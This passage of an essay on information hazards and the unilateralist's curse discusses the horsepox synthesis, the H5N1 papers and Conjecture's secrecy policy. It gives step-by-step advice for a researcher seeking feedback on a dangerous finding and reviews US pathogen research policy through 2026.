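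Flerov's letter may have had little effect. *Georgy Flerov*, a profile by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it. A spy had already sent Moscow a British report that concluded a bomb was feasible. In *David Holloway’s Interview* with the same museum, Holloway says information about German work also reached Stalin, who ordered a project in September 1942. Soviet physicists had also learned from open publications. Two of them based an important calculation on a paper by Rudolf Peierls, a physicist in Britain who later recalled wondering whether to publish it.

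Even so, Flerov's inference shows that a group can reveal information by going silent together. If a dozen active researchers stop publishing in the same month, an informed reader is more likely to notice than if one of them abandons a paper. The group could make the gap less obvious by withholding only the dangerous results and publishing the rest.

### The horsepox synthesis

News broke in 2017 that researchers at the University of Alberta had built horsepox, a virus many people thought was extinct, from manufactured DNA. Horsepox doesn't infect humans but is related to the virus that causes smallpox. The team, led by David Evans, wanted to test it as a safer smallpox vaccine and published its work in January 2018. Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse, in which one scientist out of 100 might pursue research that the others would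 leave alone.

Accounts differ on how widely the team consulted. In *Horsepox and the need for a new norm, more transparency*, Inglesby (2018) states that Evans belonged to the WHO committee that oversees smallpox research but didn't seek its approval, and that the committee heard about the work only after he had finished. In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, Noyce and Evans (2018) reply that they told WHO about their research interests and obtained every institutional approval they needed. They also commissioned a legal review and asked four Canadian federal agencies to evaluate the paper. Both accounts can be true, because telling WHO about a research interest isn't the same as asking its experts whether to proceed.

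Broader consultation might have revealed another way to get the virus. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a natural sample and, according to Inglesby, would have shared it. NPR (2018) reported that Evans had found this sample in 2014, but that Seth Lederman, whose company funded the work, didn't know it was available. Lederman said he would not have been interested in the synthesis if he had known. Noyce and Evans say they also made the virus because synthesis offered commercial freedom to operate.

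Experts still disagree about the value of the work. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, finds the scientific case for the vaccine weak and the business case weaker. But DiEuliis and Gronvall (2018), in an erratum to their own assessment, write that publication may help only experienced people, because much of the information was already available. Noyce and Evans likewise argue that the work requires advanced training and insider knowledge. The case resembles the curse in that an optimistic team went ahead, but we can't confirm that it is an example, because we don't know how many other teams had considered the experiment and declined, or whether they would have been right.

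The clearest weakness was at the end of the process. Several scientists and public health experts urged the publisher to reject the paper, but its internal committee approved it. Inglesby points out that even if many journals refuse a paper, "it only requires one willing publication" for it to appear. If five journals each had a 16% chance of wrongly accepting a harmful paper, and the researchers tried them one after another, the paper would be published 58% of the time.

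### The case for dissenters

The strongest evidence against the principle of conformity is that many advances in history began with people who defied their contemporaries. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong forum post, lists Ignaz Semmelweis, Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman among its examples. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is "not at all clear" that universal conformity would have made the past better. In an earlier draft of their paper, they acknowledged that, under the principle, Galileo should perhaps have obeyed the Church.

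The post argues that people already have plenty of reasons to conform, including loyalty to their friends and the risk of losing funding, promotion or their freedom. A general rule against acting alone would add to this pressure and slow progress. The post adds that in fields such as weapons technology, people already understand the dangers, and well-meaning individuals cause little of the harm. It therefore recommends arguing about specific harms instead of appealing to a vague rule.

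Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember successful rebels more easily than those who caused damage. They add that the curse may have been useful in the past because it offset excessive deference to authority, but that the pressure to defer may now be much weaker in science, where researchers win prizes for being original and first. These replies are plausible, but the paper doesn't measure the pressure to defer or the pressure to be original, so it can't show that today's scientists are too willing to act alone.

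*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) is a better guide to when the principle matters. Armstrong accepts the theory but notes that society often limits the harm from individual mistakes. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it to the next stage, because later tests exist to find dangerous drugs. Markets similarly benefit when entrepreneurs try ideas that most people think will fail. The curse is more serious where no such safeguards exist, especially with new technologies, poorly regulated activities and small chances of enormous harm. One of Armstrong's examples is research that alters flu viruses.

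This answers much of the historical objection. Semmelweis could have stopped the handwashing on his unit if more patients had died, but nobody can withdraw a dangerous method from everyone who has read it. Researchers should have much more freedom to defend an unpopular theory than to make an irreversible release. This distinction is harder to apply when the theory is the hazard, because a researcher can't "defy in thought" publicly without acting alone. She can still argue privately for publication and explain why she thinks the others are wrong.

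### Who gets a vote

Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers is a harder case. These secret documents showed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most people with access to them presumably opposed releasing them, so an imaginary vote among those people would have gone against the leak.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the vote might have gone the other way if it had included outsiders. A commenter on the LessWrong post raises a different problem, that many of Ellsberg's colleagues were involved in what the papers revealed. The model assumes that everyone is trying to serve the common good. If a majority is protecting itself, a dissenter has much less reason to treat its opposition as evidence. Our researcher should similarly give little weight to a vendor's objection if the vendor is only worried about a bad headline, but take it seriously if the vendor can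 show that suppliers need another month to install a repair.

The choice of voters can also bias the result, even if everyone acts in good faith. People who think an experiment is a bad idea may never acquire the skills to do it, so a vote among those who can do it will favour going ahead. Bostrom and colleagues consider including everyone competent to judge the project, or everyone it would affect. They ask whether the approval of two out of three people who could start a project should outweigh the objections of millions who would bear the consequences, and whether someone who intends to ignore the result should have a vote. They leave these questions open, noting only that the people able to act are often the easiest to identify.

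A large majority may also represent very few independent opinions. In an example from another comment on the post, 90% of a population follows one religion and takes its view from a single guru. The other 10% follow many different teachers, who all disagree with the guru. A majority vote would favour the guru's view, but the minority's agreement may be better evidence because its members reached it separately. The commenter advises people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally". The example gives the researcher another reason to ask each colleague separately.

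### Silence can be unilateral too

The curse can also stop good projects. When an action needs everyone's consent, the most pessimistic person decides. Bostrom and colleagues cite the United Nations Security Council, where any of five permanent members can veto most resolutions. Some vetoes serve national interests, but others may reflect an honest but mistaken view of the common good. This is mathematically the original problem with the signs reversed, so the first and last rows of the table are mirror images.

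The principle of conformity therefore also applies to objectors. A co-author who can block a paper, for instance, should be wary of her own pessimism. By symmetry, each person in the four-person example should veto a project only if her own estimate is below about −1, not whenever it is below zero.

Whether silence amounts to a veto depends on who else can act. If five testers know about the flaw and any of them may report it, one person's silence doesn't prevent a repair, but if only the researcher knows, her silence does. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might produce an enormous explosion, and at first he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues. He later left the American bomb project because he had come to believe that he had overestimated the German threat. He had relied largely on his own judgement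 both in staying silent and in confiding, and by the time he reconsidered confiding, he could no longer take back what he had told his colleagues.

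## How to ask for feedback before acting

Consulting people about a finding also spreads it, so the researcher who found the order-screening flaw needs to learn whether others expect harm while telling them as little as she can. She can do this in steps, starting with those that reveal least. These steps are based mostly on theory and a few organisations' experience rather than on trials, so she should adapt them where they don't fit her case.

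### Write down the harm

Before contacting anyone, she should write down who would learn what from her paper, what they could do with it, and what would happen if she said nothing. Her note might read: "A buyer refused by one supplier could learn how to get the same order past another. Until the vendor hears about the gap, anyone else who finds it can use it too." If she can't put a worry in this form, it may just be unease about the topic. If the harm she describes is small, she can publish without asking anybody.

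The note also preserves her own opinion. 80,000 Hours distinguishes a person's "impression", which is what seems best to them, from their "all considered view", which takes account of what others think. It advises people to form their own impressions, so that they add to the group's knowledge, but generally to base high-stakes decisions on the all-considered view. If she starts by asking others, she may never find out what she would have thought on her own.

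### Ask in general terms

People can often give useful advice about a finding without knowing what it is. *We summarized the top info hazard articles*, published by the project incubator Nonlinear, notes that the biologist Kevin Esvelt persuades people that some knowledge is dangerous by describing imaginary technologies instead of real ones. It adds that the argument often still works when made a few levels more abstract.

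Our researcher could ask a colleague to imagine a lock used by several hundred shops, which opens if someone pushes the door in a certain way. Would the colleague first tell the locksmith, the shops or the police? The answer would apply fairly well to her flaw, and the colleague would learn nothing about chemicals. A first message could be equally general:

> **Subject: Advice on the timing of a paper**
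>
> I have a result about a safeguard that many organisations use. Publishing it could help the people who maintain the safeguard, but also people who want to get round it. I'd like advice before I decide whom to tell. I'm leaving out the details for now. By the 14th, could you tell me whether you have dealt with anything similar, whom you would tell first, and whether you have any stake in the result coming out? Please reply only to me. I'm free to talk on Thursday afternoon if you'd prefer.

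The message leaves out the industry, the program and the kind of gap. It also leaves out the words "dangerous" and "information hazard" and any request not to guess, since these might make the reader curious. A colleague who already knows that she studies order screening will still work out a lot, so she should send it first to people who don't know that.

A colleague who is asked a general question can give only general advice, such as telling whoever maintains the safeguard. They can't say whether the vendor involved can repair it.

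### Choose a few people who differ

Anyone who hears the details might accidentally reveal them. *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), which the AI safety company Conjecture wrote for its staff, gives the chance that 30 people all keep a secret as 74% if each is 99% reliable, 21% if each is 95% reliable and 4% if each is 90% reliable. By the same arithmetic, at 95% reliability each, five people would all keep the secret 77% of the time, and two would do so 90% of the time.

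80,000 Hours, on the other hand, recommends gathering many views, because the combined view of many non-experts can easily beat that of a few experts. The researcher can follow both pieces of advice by asking ten people the general question and showing the details to two or three.

Those two or three people should differ in what they know and what they stand to gain. Her supervisor would share the credit for the paper, while the vendor would prefer to avoid the publicity. People who study threats for a living have interests too. Nonlinear's notes mention that biosecurity researchers can be tempted to point to particular risks to justify their own existence.

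She might ask a compliance officer at one of the suppliers, a retired customs investigator, and a statistician from another department. The investigator knows how buyers get round controls, and the statistician can check her test and has no stake in whether it is published. She needs the compliance officer, who would have to defend against the misuse, because outsiders can easily imagine how an attacker would use a finding but seldom know whether a warning would get the problem fixed.

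### Reveal detail in stages

Each reviewer should start with the general description and get more detail only when they need it to answer a question. The investigator needs to know what kind of order gets through, and the compliance officer needs to know which program is at fault. Only the statistician needs the method and the data, and nobody needs the names of the suppliers that accepted her orders. But at least one person has to see the evidence itself, because a general description can't reveal a mistake in the test. As the botulinum case showed, such a mistake can last a long time when few people are able to check.

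Conjecture tells its staff to share secrets by word of mouth where possible. Writing leaves more traces, often without the writer's knowledge. For example, Google Docs keeps deleted text in a document's history, so Conjecture recommends giving named people view-only access that hides the history. Spoken conversations need some care too, because video-call software may produce a transcript. The researcher could show the statistician her data on her own laptop and take it home afterwards.

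Before revealing anything, she should also ask each person whether they can keep it confidential. A compliance officer, for example, may have a duty to report a gap to an employer or a regulator. Reporting it might be a good outcome, but she should know about that duty in advance.

### Ask specific questions and collect the answers separately

If she asks "Is this an information hazard?", almost anyone could truthfully answer yes. More specific questions are harder to answer carelessly:

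- Is the result correct, and what would you check?
- Who could do something with it that they can't do now?
- What do you expect to happen if I tell nobody for six months?
- If I publish the full paper, how likely is serious harm, in per cent, and what would you count as serious?
- What is the smallest change that would remove your objection?

The question about silence makes reviewers compare publication with its real alternative, in which the gap stays open. She asks for percentages because two reviewers can both write "unlikely" when one means 20% and the other 0.5%. Asking separately about likelihood and severity can also show what a disagreement is about. If one reviewer expects a 1% chance of 1,000 units of harm and another expects a 20% chance of 50 units, they disagree about both likelihood and severity, but both expect an average loss of 10 units. The last question gives her a way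 to respond to an objection besides accepting or ignoring it.

A researcher should collect all the answers before the reviewers talk to one another, because people who hear earlier answers may follow them. Suppose a statistician, an investigator and a compliance officer put the chance of serious harm at 3%, 5% and 60%. The researcher will naturally ask the officer what the others have missed, and may learn that suppliers install no updates during their busiest season. In a meeting where the other two spoke first, the officer might have said 15% and not mentioned the updates. Averaging the three answers to 23% would also hide the disagreement.

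Discussion is useful once all the reviewers have answered. The researcher can share their reasons without names, in general terms if some reviewers know less than others, and then ask each reviewer for a second estimate.

### Set a deadline, a default and a date to look again

She should tell the reviewers when she needs their answers and what she will do if they don't reply. Silence isn't approval, but if she waits for every reply, one unanswered email can leave the flaw unfixed for months. Her default plan should be easy to reverse and should not keep defenders from learning about the flaw. For instance, she could say that if fewer than two reviewers have replied by the 14th, she will report the flaw to the vendor and hold the paper back for another month.

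Her conference deadline is a poor reason to hurry. Conjecture gives the example of an employee at a social event who hears a good idea related to a secret project from someone they may never meet again. The company says the employee should still not mention the project, and calls the time its process takes "a feature and not a bug". Waiting works well for a research idea, but less well for a flaw that attackers may be about to find, because at least the vendor should hear about it quickly.

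Finally, she should record whom she told, how much each person knows, what they answered, and what she decided and why, leaving out the technical details. Without this record, she may forget in a few months that the investigator never learned the program's name, and mention it to him. Conjecture keeps a similar list for each restricted project and accepts that the list is itself a minor security risk. Her record should also include a date for reviewing the decision and any event that should prompt an earlier review, such as a repair or a rival's paper.

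### How to read the answers

80,000 Hours recommends discussing a project with informed people and trying to agree on its value. If a significant minority still thinks the project will do significant harm, it advises against going ahead. Doubts about a project's usefulness count for much less, but reviewers often mix the two kinds of doubt, so the researcher will have to separate them.

| Answer | What it tells her | What she can do |
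|---|---|---|
| "I doubt anyone will read this" | The reviewer sees little benefit but hasn't predicted harm | Carry on, if she has reason to disagree |
| "A buyer could reuse your test orders" | There is a specific harm that she can check | Remove the orders and ask again |
| "The vendor will be furious" | Publication has a cost, though perhaps not for the public | Ask whether anyone would be less safe |
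| "Don't publish, but I can't say why" | The reason may be hazardous, or there may not be one | Ask the reviewer to explain it to someone they both trust |
| No reply | Nothing about the danger | Send one reminder, then follow the default |

Requiring the expected harm to be serious saves many good projects. In the earlier model with five independent reviewers, there is a 58% chance that at least one reviewer expects a good project (V* = +1) to do some harm. If "serious" means an estimate below −1, the chance that at least one expects serious harm is only 11%. For a harmful project (V* = −1), that chance is still 97%.

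The rule has mixed results. If the French physicists had followed it in 1939, they would have held back, since Szilard and several others feared serious harm, and that would probably have been the better decision. But if the COPCOV team had followed it in 2020, they would have abandoned their trial, because regulators and ethics committees in many countries feared for the volunteers. Many of those bodies were relying on the same discredited paper, so she should count independent reasons for expecting harm rather than people who object.

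"Significant minority" is also too vague for a small group, where one objector may be a third of the reviewers. With three reviewers, it seems better to stop if any of them describes a specific route to serious harm and the others can't explain why it would fail. She should apply this test to each option separately, because a reviewer who objects to publishing the full paper next month may not object to telling the vendor tomorrow.

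80,000 Hours says people can give their own impressions more weight when they can point to information that others lack. For example, the researcher may know that the vendor has already tested a repair. But if she can safely tell the objector, she should do that and ask again before overruling anyone.

### Conjecture's levels of secrecy

An organisation can settle most of these questions before anyone has a finding. Conjecture, founded in March 2022, works on alignment, or making AI systems behave as people intend. It expected some of this work to produce insights that would also make AI more powerful, so in July 2022 it published rules for keeping those insights from spreading.

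The rules apply only to information that could speed up AI progress, not to information that is merely embarrassing. Conjecture lists five presumed hazards. Three are code, techniques and specific theories that would let people train AI systems faster. The other two are attention hazards, in which outsiders learn that the company uses, or is interested in using, an already public method.

| Level | Who may know | What it takes to move a project here from the stricter level |
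|---|---|---|
| Secret | People named on a written list | Not applicable |
| Private | Members of named groups, such as another research organisation | Every member of the project and the coordinator agree |
| Public | Anyone | Every member agrees, and so does a strong majority of trusted outsiders |

The coordinator knows about every secret and private project and settles doubtful cases. At Conjecture this was Connor Leahy, the chief executive. To add someone to a secret project, a member first talks to the project's leader and then gives the other members a chance to object. If anyone objects, the coordinator decides. The coordinator can also veto someone everyone else accepts, but should do so only because of private information against that person.

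Anyone may ask to start a project in secret, and the coordinator has to justify a refusal. Making a project secret after it has been shared more widely is harder. The person who proposes it has to justify the change, and the company warns that a clumsy attempt could attract attention. It advises against moving anything from public to private.

A unanimity rule alone will often keep a project secret. If each member independently has a 90% chance of agreeing to release, three members all agree 73% of the time, but ten do so only 35% of the time. The most pessimistic member therefore decides whether to release, and a project that involves more people becomes harder to release even though more people already know about it. This would be reasonable for a finding that could cause a catastrophe, but it probably keeps too much hidden when the finding is a modest technical result.

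The rules also give the coordinator a great deal of power. Only he is guaranteed to see everything the company is hiding, so staff who want to question its overall direction may lack the facts to do so. He also decides whether someone broke the rules on purpose, and anyone he finds did so is dismissed immediately. To limit this power, the company requires him to explain such a verdict to everyone who knows the secret, and if he is the suspect, the next person in line judges the case.

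Conjecture took the strain that secrecy puts on staff seriously, partly because a stressed or isolated person is more likely to reveal something. It considered not assigning anyone solely to secret projects, and letting staff tell a trusted friend the outline of a project for emotional support, though it didn't promise to do either. It also wanted people to be able to keep a secret without losing standing among their colleagues. This is a good reason to have a written rule, because an employee can then say "our policy doesn't let me discuss this" without insulting the person asking.

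The plan for outside reviewers was the least finished part of the policy. Conjecture named four people it was considering, all alignment researchers, and said it was still contacting candidates. Alignment researchers would understand the technical risk, but they might also share assumptions that someone from another field would question. Conjecture said little about which findings are hazardous beyond its five examples, and it promised better guidelines after a trial of some months. A shorter version, Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), kept the requirement for outside approval but left out the four names and the promise of better guidelines.

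### What became of the policy

Conjecture hoped that other organisations would adopt similar rules, so that researchers at different organisations could talk more freely, each knowing what the other could repeat. Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) reported in *Conjecture*, a review of the company's first eight months, that the policy was binding on all employees and that many people had praised it. But by November 2022 no other organisation had publicly committed to anything similar, and as far as they knew only one had done so privately. Four months is a short time in which to judge a policy. Still, it is easier for other organisations to praise the rules than to adopt them, because adopting them would slow their own work.

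The same review shows how hard it is to get feedback on work while keeping it secret. Leahy and colleagues concluded that the company had spent too long polishing its research, and decided to publish rougher work sooner so that outsiders could criticise it. They exempted hazardous information, so the riskiest work would get the least criticism.

In their literature review *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues call responsible publication policies an important priority for AI laboratories but warn that they are difficult to design. One difficulty is that a rule can assign the publication decision to someone without giving them any guidance on how to make it.

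The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, has tried to fill that gap for findings from tests of whether AI models could contribute to biological harm. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sets out separate guidelines for each level of disclosure, including what developers should share only within networks of trusted experts and what they should keep private. Under these guidelines, developers share information more widely only when they are highly confident that this won't create an information or attention hazard. The Forum wrote the guidelines with experts in the field and expects to revise them as models improve.

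Guidelines like these are easier to apply than a general instruction to be careful, because a developer can compare a draft report with them line by line. But they work best for findings that resemble earlier ones. No tier covers what the order-screening researcher has found, so she would still need to ask people.

### When experts disagree

Even senior people in biosecurity disagree about what counts as hazardous, so the advice a researcher gets may depend mainly on whom she asks. 80,000 Hours suggests giving more weight to people with a good track record on similar judgements than to those with impressive credentials. That is sensible where such records exist, but they rarely exist for information hazards, because nobody finds out whether a blocked paper would have done harm, and a reviewer who approves a paper that turns out to be harmless may have judged well or been lucky.

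Agreement between reviewers is weak evidence too, since they may share a mistake. Their reasons are more useful to the researcher than their verdicts, because she can check some of the reasons. For example, she can find out whether suppliers stop installing updates in the busy season, but she can't check a reviewer's general sense that a topic is too sensitive.

Incentives also make an anxious reviewer more likely to say no. Reviewers may get some of the blame if they approve a harmful paper, but they lose nothing by blocking a useful one, because nobody can identify the people it would have helped. The researcher can reduce this bias by asking everyone to estimate what would be lost by withholding the paper, as well as the harm releasing it could do, and by asking one reviewer to make the best case for release.

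Friends have the opposite bias, since they don't want to disappoint her. 80,000 Hours warns that people become less willing to criticise someone as that person becomes more successful and their mistakes matter more. So a well-known professor may need a formal arrangement that gives somebody permission to object.

### What newcomers can't see

People usually learn to judge a risk by studying examples, but experts won't show beginners the clearest examples of hazardous information. A senior colleague may not be able to explain why a beginner's idea is bad, so beginners copy their seniors' conclusions without learning the reasons. Some newcomers to biosecurity concentrate on a few ideas that everyone treats as safe, such as protective equipment and germ-killing ultraviolet light, and hesitate to look for others. Secrecy also makes it harder to persuade outsiders. Officials have good reason to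 be suspicious when they are asked to spend billions on protective equipment without being told which threats would justify the expense.

A field can teach judgement without revealing current dangers. Teachers can safely discuss historical cases, such as the fission papers, in detail, and they can invent others. A written manual would give beginners a starting point, even if experts disputed parts of it. A named person who answers quick questions would help too, but only if they reply within a day or two, because beginners who have to wait a month will either publish without asking or give up.

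Giving up may be a more common problem than publishing something harmful. Some experienced AI safety researchers argue that beginners greatly overestimate the danger of publishing, and that this anxiety drives people away from the field. A first project is very unlikely to change anything, and some people would rather not write at all than ask a famous researcher to check their work. Others reply that a beginner who turns out to be wrong can't take the work back, but that is true of almost everything people post online, and it matters only if the possible harm is also large.

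Nonlinear records a similar argument that an idea a non-expert developed in one day is probably obvious to experts. One of its note-takers objects that the experts may know the idea and have agreed to keep quiet about it. This objection is a reason to be cautious about ideas for causing harm, but most first projects contain none.

Requiring every beginner to consult an expert would take a lot of experts' time. Suppose one first project in 1,000 contains a real hazard, and an expert needs an hour to check each project. Experts would spend 1,000 hours to find one hazard, and would miss it if the expert checking that project made a mistake. If beginners first applied the quick test of potency and rarity, and only 20 of them had to ask, the experts would spend 20 hours. This would work only if beginners can recognise a potent finding, which is more likely in chemistry, where they can picture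 the victim, than in abstract work on AI.

Supervision is a safeguard that takes less effort. 80,000 Hours generally recommends working in a field for at least one to three years, preferably in an established organisation, before leading a high-stakes project. A junior researcher there can raise a worry informally with a supervisor, long before it becomes a formal question for three reviewers.

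## Review by funders, journals and governments

A supervisor can advise the order-screening researcher, but can't stop another laboratory from publishing the same flaw or find out whether the police are already watching someone who exploits it. Formal reviewers can sometimes do these things. Funders and journals can turn down risky work, and can keep records that help later reviewers treat similar cases alike. Government reviewers may also have classified information, for example that a hostile group lacks the skill a paper would supply. They usually can't share it with the author, who then has to accept a decision without a way to check the reason for it.

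| Stage | Who reviews | What they can still change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | The funder, sometimes with a government board | Whether the work happens, and its design | Nobody knows the results yet |
| Approval of the experiment | A committee at the university | Methods, security, who takes part | Members may be judging a colleague |
| Submission | Editors, and any security experts they consult | Which details the paper includes | The team already has the result and may have talked about it |
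| Publication | The publisher, or a government with legal powers over the information | Timing, or whether the paper appears at all | Another journal may accept it |

Formal review also covers only certain subjects. The American rules on dangerous biology, for instance, would not apply to a study of chemical orders, so our researcher's work might not get a security review until she submitted her paper.

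In a joint statement in 2003, journal editors accepted some responsibility for the security risks of what they publish. *Dual dual-use research of concern* sets out the statement's four principles. Papers must contain enough detail for others to reproduce the work, editors should take security concerns seriously, journals need a proper process for reviewing papers that raise them, and editors should consider changing or refusing a paper if its potential harm outweighs its benefits. The first and last principles conflict when the details scientists need to repeat an experiment would also help someone use it to cause harm. Editors had to choose between these two principles in 2011, when they considered two papers on bird flu.

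### The H5N1 papers

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it didn't pass from person to person. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had similar results. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* notes that the US government had funded both projects.

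According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, Fouchier called the experiment "stupid", the result "very bad news", and the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Newspapers repeated these remarks widely, so the finding became an attention hazard long before the public could read the paper.

Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The editors sought a security review from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government on research that people could misuse. The board had no legal authority to stop or change the papers (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). In December it voted unanimously to recommend that the journals publish them only if the details needed to repeat the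 experiments were removed.

The board thought the risk of misuse outweighed the benefits to science and public health, which included better vaccines and a way to watch for dangerous mutations in wild birds. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that the board also worried, though less at first, about accidents in laboratories that tried to repeat the work. The board still wanted authorised researchers to receive the details, an early plan for what is now called managed access.

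Critics questioned how dangerous H5N1 was. By January 2012 laboratories had confirmed 577 human cases, 340 of them (59%) fatal. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* recounts the virologist Peter Palese's argument that this rate was too high because it counted only people ill enough to reach a hospital. If only one infected person in ten reached a hospital (an invented figure), the true rate would be about 6%. Michael Osterholm and a colleague replied that blood surveys supported a rate of 30% to 80%. The public health case for restraint didn't depend on which estimate was right, since a flu that spread easily and killed 6% of those infected would still be a catastrophe.

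In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues defended their work as safe and important, but voluntarily agreed to pause experiments that might make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. They planned to stop for 60 days and ended the pause after a year. Unlike the physicists of 1939, they had the support of the leading laboratories from the start, although the two most contentious experiments were already finished.

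In February, after a WHO meeting in Geneva, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. A few days later the US government asked the board to review revised manuscripts, which contained more information about how the altered viruses spread. In March the board reversed its advice and recommended publishing both papers in full, one by a unanimous vote and the other by 12 votes to 6. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* later published Fouchier's.

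The reversal has two explanations. According to *One Study, Two Paths*, the board's consensus was that the research was less dangerous than it had first seemed. But Ken Berns, a board member, said that the board had also "found out they couldn't make redaction work". No international system existed for sending the missing details to people who needed them, and no agency would take on the job. The second explanation means that the board had run out of alternatives, and would have faced the same problem with a deadlier virus.

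In the second vote, a third of the voting members still opposed full publication of one paper. They were too few to win a majority, but if the members had followed 80,000 Hours' advice to stop when a significant minority expects significant harm, the full paper would probably have stayed unpublished.

### Reviewing work that is already finished

By the time the board met, the viruses existed in two laboratories and the world's press had described them. The board could recommend publishing the papers, redacting them or withholding them, but it could no longer ask for a safer experiment. There was also no precedent for withholding the results of an approved, publicly funded project after its authors had submitted them.

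American policy made a compromise harder. Unless the government invoked its export controls, results were either open or classified under the 1985 directive on fundamental research, with "nothing in between", as *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* puts it. Classifying the papers was impractical because the teams had done the work in unclassified laboratories. Controlling the research might also have damaged cooperation under the treaty that bans biological weapons.

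The danger was foreseeable, so a funder could have raised the problem two years earlier, when it would have had more choices. It could have asked whether a less dangerous virus would answer the same question, settled in advance who would receive the details, or declined to fund the work. Epstein notes that the policy the US government adopted in March 2012 would have caught the H5N1 work at the proposal stage, since it covered that virus and any experiment expected to make it spread more easily.

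Early review works less well when the dangerous result is unexpected, as with the Australian mouse virus. Scientists for Science, a group that included both H5N1 team leaders, argued in 2014 that unexpected results make the risks and benefits of such research hard to assess. That difficulty is a weak reason to skip early review when a team plans to give a virus a dangerous property.

### American rules from 2012 to 2024

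The 2012 policy required federal agencies to look closely at research that involved any of 15 dangerous agents and was likely to have any of seven effects, such as making the agent more harmful. A project that met both tests, and that reviewers then judged to be dual-use research of concern, needed a plan to reduce the risk. The lists were easy to apply, but they did not cover dangerous experiments on unlisted microbes. Research that might start a pandemic also faced the same standard as other listed work.

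In 2013 the US health department added a stricter test for H5N1 experiments like Fouchier's, funding them only if they met seven criteria and officials above the funding agency agreed. The first criterion, which Epstein considers the most important, was that the virus could arise through natural evolution. He calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle. If a virus would never appear outside a laboratory, creating it risks an escape to prepare for a disease that nobody would otherwise face.

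Another criterion required that researchers expect to share the results broadly. Projects whose findings would have to stay secret were therefore ineligible, which moved the decision about publication to the funding stage. This was a sensible response to the H5N1 affair, but it relied on applicants and officials to predict what they would later want to withhold.

Accidents changed the debate in 2014, when leading government laboratories disclosed that they had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus and contaminated a mild flu sample with H5N1. Although none of these incidents involved creating a more dangerous virus, that October the government stopped funding some experiments on the influenza, SARS and MERS viruses until it could agree on a new policy. The health department adopted its next framework in December 2017.

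That framework depended on whether a project was "reasonably anticipated" to create or involve a dangerous pathogen. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that officials could interpret this phrase differently (*HHS' oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds*, Becker's Hospital Review). The department therefore could not be sure it was reviewing every proposal it should.

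In May 2024 the White House combined the separate rules for dual-use research and for pathogens that might cause a pandemic, and extended them to more experiments. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted tighter controls, gave the new policy an A minus (Zimmer and Mueller, The New York Times, 2024). He found it clearer than its predecessors but complained that the public would learn little about the projects under review. Epstein objected that the policy had dropped the No Blue Sky principle, although it still required a project's benefits to justify its risks.

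### The 2025 order and its replacement

Universities had prepared to follow the 2024 policy from 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). It required officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties, and the order covered work that could make a disease more harmful or more infectious. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, stopped accepting new applications for such work.

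The 120-day deadline passed on 2 September 2025 with no new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that the failure was "very disappointing". NIH also appeared to be still funding risky virus research. The government approved a replacement policy on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

The new United States Government policy bans funding for seven kinds of research that could seriously harm society. It drops the list of agents and can apply to any microbe or biological toxin. If it is unclear whether a project falls under the ban, a single independent board reviews it, normally within 90 days, and can receive information from intelligence agencies. Although the policy is mainly about dangerous organisms, it is unusually explicit about dangerous knowledge, because it names an information hazard among the harms that can count as serious.

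Journals still have only a small role in this oversight. Authors must describe their precautions in a cover letter if a journal asks, and editors "could consider" a stricter review. A plan to reduce a project's risks may also include telling publishers about the work before researchers submit a paper, which would give editors more time than they had in 2011.

Researchers have to attest in writing whether their work falls under the policy. Those who fail to recognise and report a banned result can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. But anyone who reports one has to halt the research immediately. The penalty should encourage scientists to report doubtful results, but the prospect of losing a project may discourage them from looking closely for dangerous ones.

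Both supporters and opponents of tighter rules dislike the policy's vagueness. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Lipsitch as saying it could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive". ASM (2026), the main American society of microbiologists, objected to the broad categories because if the government shut down all the research they describe, it would be harder to respond to future outbreaks.

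The suspension gives some support to that worry. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that 40 projects have been on hold since 2025. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the others involve antibodies. Forty is a small number for a country that funds so much biology, but if most of those projects are harmless, the reviewers have mainly delayed useful work.

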